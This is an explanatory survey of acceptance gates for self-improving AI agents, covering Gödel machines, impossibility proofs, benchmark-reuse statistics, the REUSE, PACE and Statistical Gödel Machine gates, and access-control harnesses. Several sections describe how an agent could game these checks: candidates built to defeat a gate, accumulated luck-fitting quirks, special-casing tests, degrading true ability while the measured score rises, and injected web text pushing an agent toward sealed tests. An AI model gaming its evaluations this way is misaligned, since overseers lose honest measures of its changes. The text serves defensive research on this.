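The strictest acceptance test requires a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches systematically for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

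The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into the initial code. These describe the hardware, the rewards, the resources that computing uses, the initial program itself, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The gate is sound relative to these axioms because anything validly proved from true axioms is also true. It also prevents the agent from accepting a small gain too early, because a proof must show that switching now is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search, which might find a better change later.

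The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine may prove that a harmful change is useful. If the utility is the number of tests passed, the machine may correctly prove that adding special cases for the tests is an improvement.

The gate is also incomplete. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved from those axioms. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that a real machine must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. He suggests that people could do little better in such cases. But engineers often make useful changes based on tests, without proof.

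*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate based on proofs can miss infinitely many improvements. In its example, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. If a candidate scores 1, we can show this by running it until it outputs 1. But to show that the candidate is an improvement, we must also show that the incumbent scores 0, and if the incumbent is still running, waiting can't rule out a later 1.

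A computer can list everything a given proof system can prove, but no computer can list every true improvement of this kind. The proof system must therefore miss infinitely many of them, because if it missed only finitely many, we could complete its list by adding those by hand.

### A candidate that defeats any automatic gate

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate, even one that isn't limited to proofs, can always reach a decision and avoid both kinds of mistake on every possible candidate. The argument below uses the same score.

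1. Take an incumbent that outputs 0. Its score is 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it outputs 1.
2. Write a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and can also obtain its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computing theory, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. The candidate runs the gate on the comparison between the incumbent and itself.
4. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1.

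If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. These are the only two cases, because the gate always reaches a decision and the candidate therefore always finishes.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. A better proxy doesn't help, because the gate in this proof is already meant to judge the true score.

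The result for a gate that judges one candidate at a time is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. Moser and colleagues extend the result to an easier task, in which a search procedure receives a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement if the list contains any. The procedure can also read the code that generates the list. The generator can still defeat it by including one candidate that outputs 0 if selected and 1 otherwise, and filling the rest of the list with copies of the incumbent.

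Adding randomness to the gate does not restore the guarantee. Suppose a gate tossed coins and had at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong about any candidate. A deterministic program could then go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least one half. That program would always be right, which the proof has already shown to be impossible.

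Keeping the gate's code secret doesn't restore the guarantee either. An agent that can't see the code can't deliberately write the candidate that the gate misjudges, but that candidate still exists, so a guarantee covering every candidate is still false. Secrecy does protect against a particular agent, although that agent can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult people, but people might also misjudge some candidates.

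The result concerns a guarantee over all possible programs, so it still allows for a sound acceptance test. Such a test can reject every candidate that it cannot verify as an improvement, including any that run a copy of the test, but it will then also reject some real improvements.

### Guarantees within a time limit

The proof relies on programs having no time limit. Suppose that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and that the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and select one that beats the incumbent, and its judgment of this time-limited score will always be correct. The candidate from the proof no longer defeats the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

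This restores the guarantee only for the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which that score rises every round while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score counts every task a program eventually gets right, and the time-limited score counts only those it gets right within the limit.

| Round | Right within the limit | Right, but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
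|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. Every change meets the gate's standard, yet after five rounds the program has lost half of its ability. The example does not depend on deception or self-referential programs. A coding agent could lose ability in the same way if its edits made easy repairs quicker by giving up on difficult ones that need an hour.

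Retesting with a longer time limit would expose the loss, because the original program would score 10 and the final one 5. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit for each round and occasionally a longer one. They leave open how much an agent could lose if it adapted to the schedule of longer tests. The example shows that such a decline is possible but not how often it happens. The decline also counts as a loss only if users would have waited for the slow answers.

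### Three errors in reusing a benchmark

The time-limited gate can calculate its score exactly, but most real gates estimate theirs from a sample of tasks, so luck also affects their decisions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three errors that arise when a system uses the same sample throughout a run.

Picking the best of several candidates favours those that were lucky on the sample, as in the earlier example of forty edits. Testing in many rounds also makes it more likely that at least one useless change is accepted. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, 100 independent tests of useless changes will accept at least one about 99.4% of the time. Both errors would occur even with new tasks in every round. A standard remedy for both, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons.

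Adapting to earlier results is harder to correct for. If the agent learns that one kind of edit did well on these 2,000 tasks, it will propose similar edits, so its later candidates will partly fit the quirks of those tasks. Ordinary statistical tests, even with a Bonferroni correction, assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidate.

### How REUSE divides its error budget

Sun and colleagues propose a gate called REUSE that accounts for all three errors. It keeps the evaluation tasks sealed and reports to the agent only which candidate, if any, it has accepted. The agent can use separate development data as it likes.

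REUSE runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores those that both pass or both fail. If the candidate is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining task. REUSE then calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would produce at least as many wins, and accepts the candidate only if that probability is small enough.

The threshold depends on the history of the run. Let α be the permitted chance of any false acceptance in the whole run, K the number of candidates in each round, t the current round and p the number of changes accepted so far. The error budget for one comparison is

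δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from the t − 1 earlier ones. The first two factors spread the budget over rounds and numbers of acceptances. The others allow for every history that could have led to this point, and for the K candidates in the current round.

Counting histories deals with adaptation. The agent learns about the sealed tasks only through the gate's decisions, so for any sequence of decisions, its next candidates depend only on its development data and random choices. REUSE can therefore treat all possible comparisons as if they had been planned in advance, and divide the budget among them.

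With K = 8 and α = 0.05, the first comparison has a budget of 0.05/(2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016. By round 100, after three acceptances, about 80 million histories are possible, and the budget for one comparison is about 4 in 10¹⁶. REUSE uses half of each budget for the test and half for a cautious estimate of the gain. If the candidate and incumbent differ on 100 tasks, the candidate must win 67 of them in round 1 and 89 in round 100.

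The budget has shrunk by a factor of about four trillion, but the gain that the gate can detect has only slightly more than doubled. If the two versions differ on a fraction d of the tasks, and the benchmark has n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n).

When d is 10% and n is 2,000, this is 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.0 in round 100. With 10,000 tasks, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7 percentage points. The increase is modest because the formula depends on the square root of the logarithm of the budget.

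A small benchmark still can't support many rounds. With only the coding agent's 100 practice tasks, a candidate that passed every task the incumbent passes would also have to pass 11 that the incumbent fails to be accepted in the first round, and 53 in round 100. If the incumbent already passes 50 tasks, it fails only 50, so no candidate could meet the round 100 requirement.

Sun and colleagues show that, for a broad class of gates, the threshold must rise at a similar rate to REUSE's to withstand an adversarial agent, so REUSE's strictness isn't only the result of a cautious proof. The agent can add a different meaningless quirk to each of many slightly improved candidates. The gate tends to accept candidates whose quirks happen to suit the sealed tasks. After enough acceptances, the agent submits a candidate that has all the successful quirks but no real improvement. Each quirk slightly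 raises the score on these tasks by luck, so together they can pass a threshold that hasn't risen enough. Like REUSE, SEAL reveals only its decisions, but it doesn't tighten its threshold as they accumulate.

### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the gate on a program that classifies forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program. The researchers repeated every run with 30 random seeds and counted an accepted change as false if it did not raise accuracy on 50,000 separate examples. The simplest rule, best-of-K, accepted the proposed change with the largest gain on the test items.

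| Rule | Accepted changes, 2,000 test items | False | Final gain (points) | False, 10,000 test items | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni correction | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

REUSE made no false acceptances and ended with almost the same gain as best-of-K. About 19% of best-of-K's acceptances were false, but the worst lost only 0.89 points, and later improvements made up for the losses. So in this experiment REUSE produced a more reliable record of changes but not a better classifier. That reliability would matter more where one bad change can do lasting harm.

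The comparison also involves more than the acceptance rule. With REUSE, the search used development data to improve a draft and submitted it to the sealed test only when the gains looked convincing. In a later set of ten runs, it averaged only 4.3 sealed tests per run, which saves much of the error budget. A fourth sealed test of a single candidate, after three acceptances, has a budget of about 0.0001, which makes the detectable gain 3.1 points in the earlier example. When the researchers instead submitted one candidate every round, the gate accepted an average of only one change per run with 2,000 items, compared with 3.2 in the main experiment.

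To check that the sealed test made a difference, the researchers weakened the screening on development data. In ten runs with 10,000 items, REUSE rejected all nine submissions that were not improvements. A version without the sealed test, which accepted every submission, let through six that were not improvements. The two versions reached similar final accuracy, as in the main experiment.

### Testing each candidate by betting

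*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a simpler gate that can stop a test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Like REUSE, it considers only tasks on which the candidate and incumbent differ. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time the candidate wins and halves it each time the candidate loses. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss.

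If the candidate is no better, these are at best fair bets, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate checks it. An ordinary test lacks this guarantee, because each extra check is another chance for a significant result to arise by luck.

ZayxShawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models whose prompts changed over many rounds. In one set of runs, the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. A rule that accepted any change with a higher score on 40 problems made 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate check classed 72% to 100% of them as false. In the smallest model, these changes reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

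In another set, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large real improvement. PACE accepted only that removal. When the harm was milder, PACE gained 14 points of accuracy, while the simple rule gained 18 but also accepted some harmful changes. PACE therefore missed some improvement by avoiding false acceptances.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. PACE also reuses its tasks without adjusting for what the agent has learned from them. ZayxShawn treats that effect as an empirical question and claims no guarantee for a whole run. The separate 5% test in the REUSE experiment was a simplified version of PACE. It made four false acceptances out of 193, which is evidence that such a gate can work well without a guarantee.

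### A statistical Gödel machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with statistical evidence and limits the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run. The agent can screen candidates by any method, but before accepting one, the gate freezes it and tests it on new random samples. One version of the rule allows the kth test an error rate of α/[k(k + 1)], so the rates add up to at most α however many tests there are.

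The new samples make the rule much less strict than REUSE. With α = 0.05, the 100th test has an error rate of about 5 in a million, compared with 4 in 10¹⁶ for REUSE in the earlier example. The gate doesn't need to count possible histories, because the agent could not have adapted its candidate to data that didn't yet exist. The drawback is that each test needs new data.

In one experiment, the researchers chose settings for a numerical method across 2,000 simulated runs. When the gate used a quick screening test, 76.5% of runs included a false acceptance. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false acceptances and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, neither method made a false acceptance and both reached the same final result, so the extra testing brought no benefit.

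Limiting errors over the whole run also brought little benefit in these experiments. A gate that allowed a 5% error rate on each test did just as well on the numerical task and used fewer resources. In other simulations, the Statistical Gödel Machine reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but most of the false acceptances it prevented were of harmless changes with no effect. It also missed more real improvements and ended with lower performance.

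Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The gate accepted a version trained at a lower learning rate, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the gate rejected it because it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on 25,000 new random draws. A later check on the separate images found a gain of only 0.04 points.

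Because the error rates shrink, the expected number of accepted changes is finite if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, even if the agent keeps finding real improvements. The designers can avoid this by making later tests larger. Resetting the error budget would also allow more changes, but the guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

### Paying only for net progress

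Another approach is to limit how far total measured progress can exceed total real progress, without guaranteeing each step. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, apply this to an older idea of Schmidhuber's, that an agent should earn reward when its model of the world gets better at predicting, or equivalently compressing, its data. Their reward at each step is the fall in the model's prediction error on a fixed, sealed set of examples:

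reward = old error − new error.

The rewards add up to the first error minus the last, because the intermediate errors cancel. Suppose the error falls from 1.0 to 0.6, rises back to 1.0 and falls to 0.6 again. The rewards are 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, which add up to the true improvement of 0.4. If the designers ignored negative rewards, the agent would earn 0.8, and could earn more by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same facts.

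The error measured on a finite set of examples only approximates the true error. Let Δ be the largest gap between the two for any model the agent could reach. The total measured improvement depends only on the errors of the first and last models, so, as in the Two-Gate rule, it overstates the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the agent takes. If errors lie between 0 and 1, the agent can reach 1,000 models, and the sealed set has 10,000 random examples, then 2Δ is at most about 0.05 with 95% confidence.

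Here too, the guarantee weakens as the agent gains access to more models. If it can rewrite a single 1,000-byte file in any way, the same formula gives a limit of about 1.05, which is useless because errors can't exceed 1. REUSE avoids this problem by restricting what the agent can learn about the sealed tasks, rather than which models it can become.

Mittal and Gupta tested what happens when the conditions fail. A model that trained directly on a sealed set of 24 examples appeared to improve by 2.39 while its performance on new examples fell by 1.50. When the agent earned reward for progress on data it had chosen itself, measured progress was about 40 times the progress on the sealed set. An attacker that saw exact scores from the sealed set pushed the overstatement well above the 2Δ threshold in all 20 runs, but rounding the scores kept the overstatement below the threshold.

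### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

All these guarantees depend on the agent being unable to read the sealed tasks or change the gate, so the designers need access controls as well as statistics. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer. A certificate issued under the existing rules does not authorise a change to those rules.

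*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that enforces such limits while letting agents write new tools. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Every operation on a file, a network or another program requires a token, which the harness creates only if the agent has permission. An agent cannot grant itself new permissions, and any agent it creates receives no more permissions than its parent.

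When an agent writes a new tool, the tool can use only the tokens the agent already holds. The coding agent could therefore build a better routine for searching files but could not use it to open the sealed tests. Text on a malicious web page could lead the agent to try, but the attempt would fail because the text cannot change what the agent's tokens allow.

L3M also separates the power to write something from the power to approve it. For example, an agent can edit the instructions for building a program, but a human must approve them before they run. The approval applies to the exact bytes that the human read, so any later edit cancels it. Designers could protect an acceptance gate in the same way.

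Restricting the information that passes between agents also helps. In one design, an agent that reads an untrusted web page can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", which conveys at most about 1.6 bits per question. REUSE needs a similarly narrow channel between the gate and the agent that proposes changes. The limit holds only if nothing else, such as reply time, reveals more.

The proofs in L3M cover individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together as intended, but they have not proved this for the whole system. The protection also depends on people granting sensible permissions, and it does not cover an agent with an unrestricted command line. The paper describes how agents could run experiments to improve other agents within these limits, but it reports no measured gains. It also states that nothing in the system shows that an edit is correct.

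### When the benchmark measures the wrong thing

Even a perfectly protected gate can accept a harmful change if its tasks leave out something that matters. We can divide the error in a measured score into two parts:

measured score − goal = (measured score − average score over all such tasks) + (average score over all such tasks − goal).

The statistical gates limit the first part, which comes from using a finite sample, but not the second, because every task they use comes from the same faulty measure. Wu and colleagues say that no accounting of the error budget can repair a misspecified objective, and ZayxShawn notes that PACE cannot certify improvements that its tasks do not measure.

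More data can even make the wrong decision more likely. Suppose the edit that made the earlier system skip security certificate checks raises its average score by 4 points because the benchmark doesn't penalise insecure code. With 200 tasks, as in the first round of the earlier REUSE example, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 8.5 points, so the gate will probably reject the edit. With 2,000 tasks it is 2.7 points, so the gate will probably accept it. The larger sample only gives better evidence that the edit raises the average score, which it does. To detect the harm, the designers would have to measure security separately.
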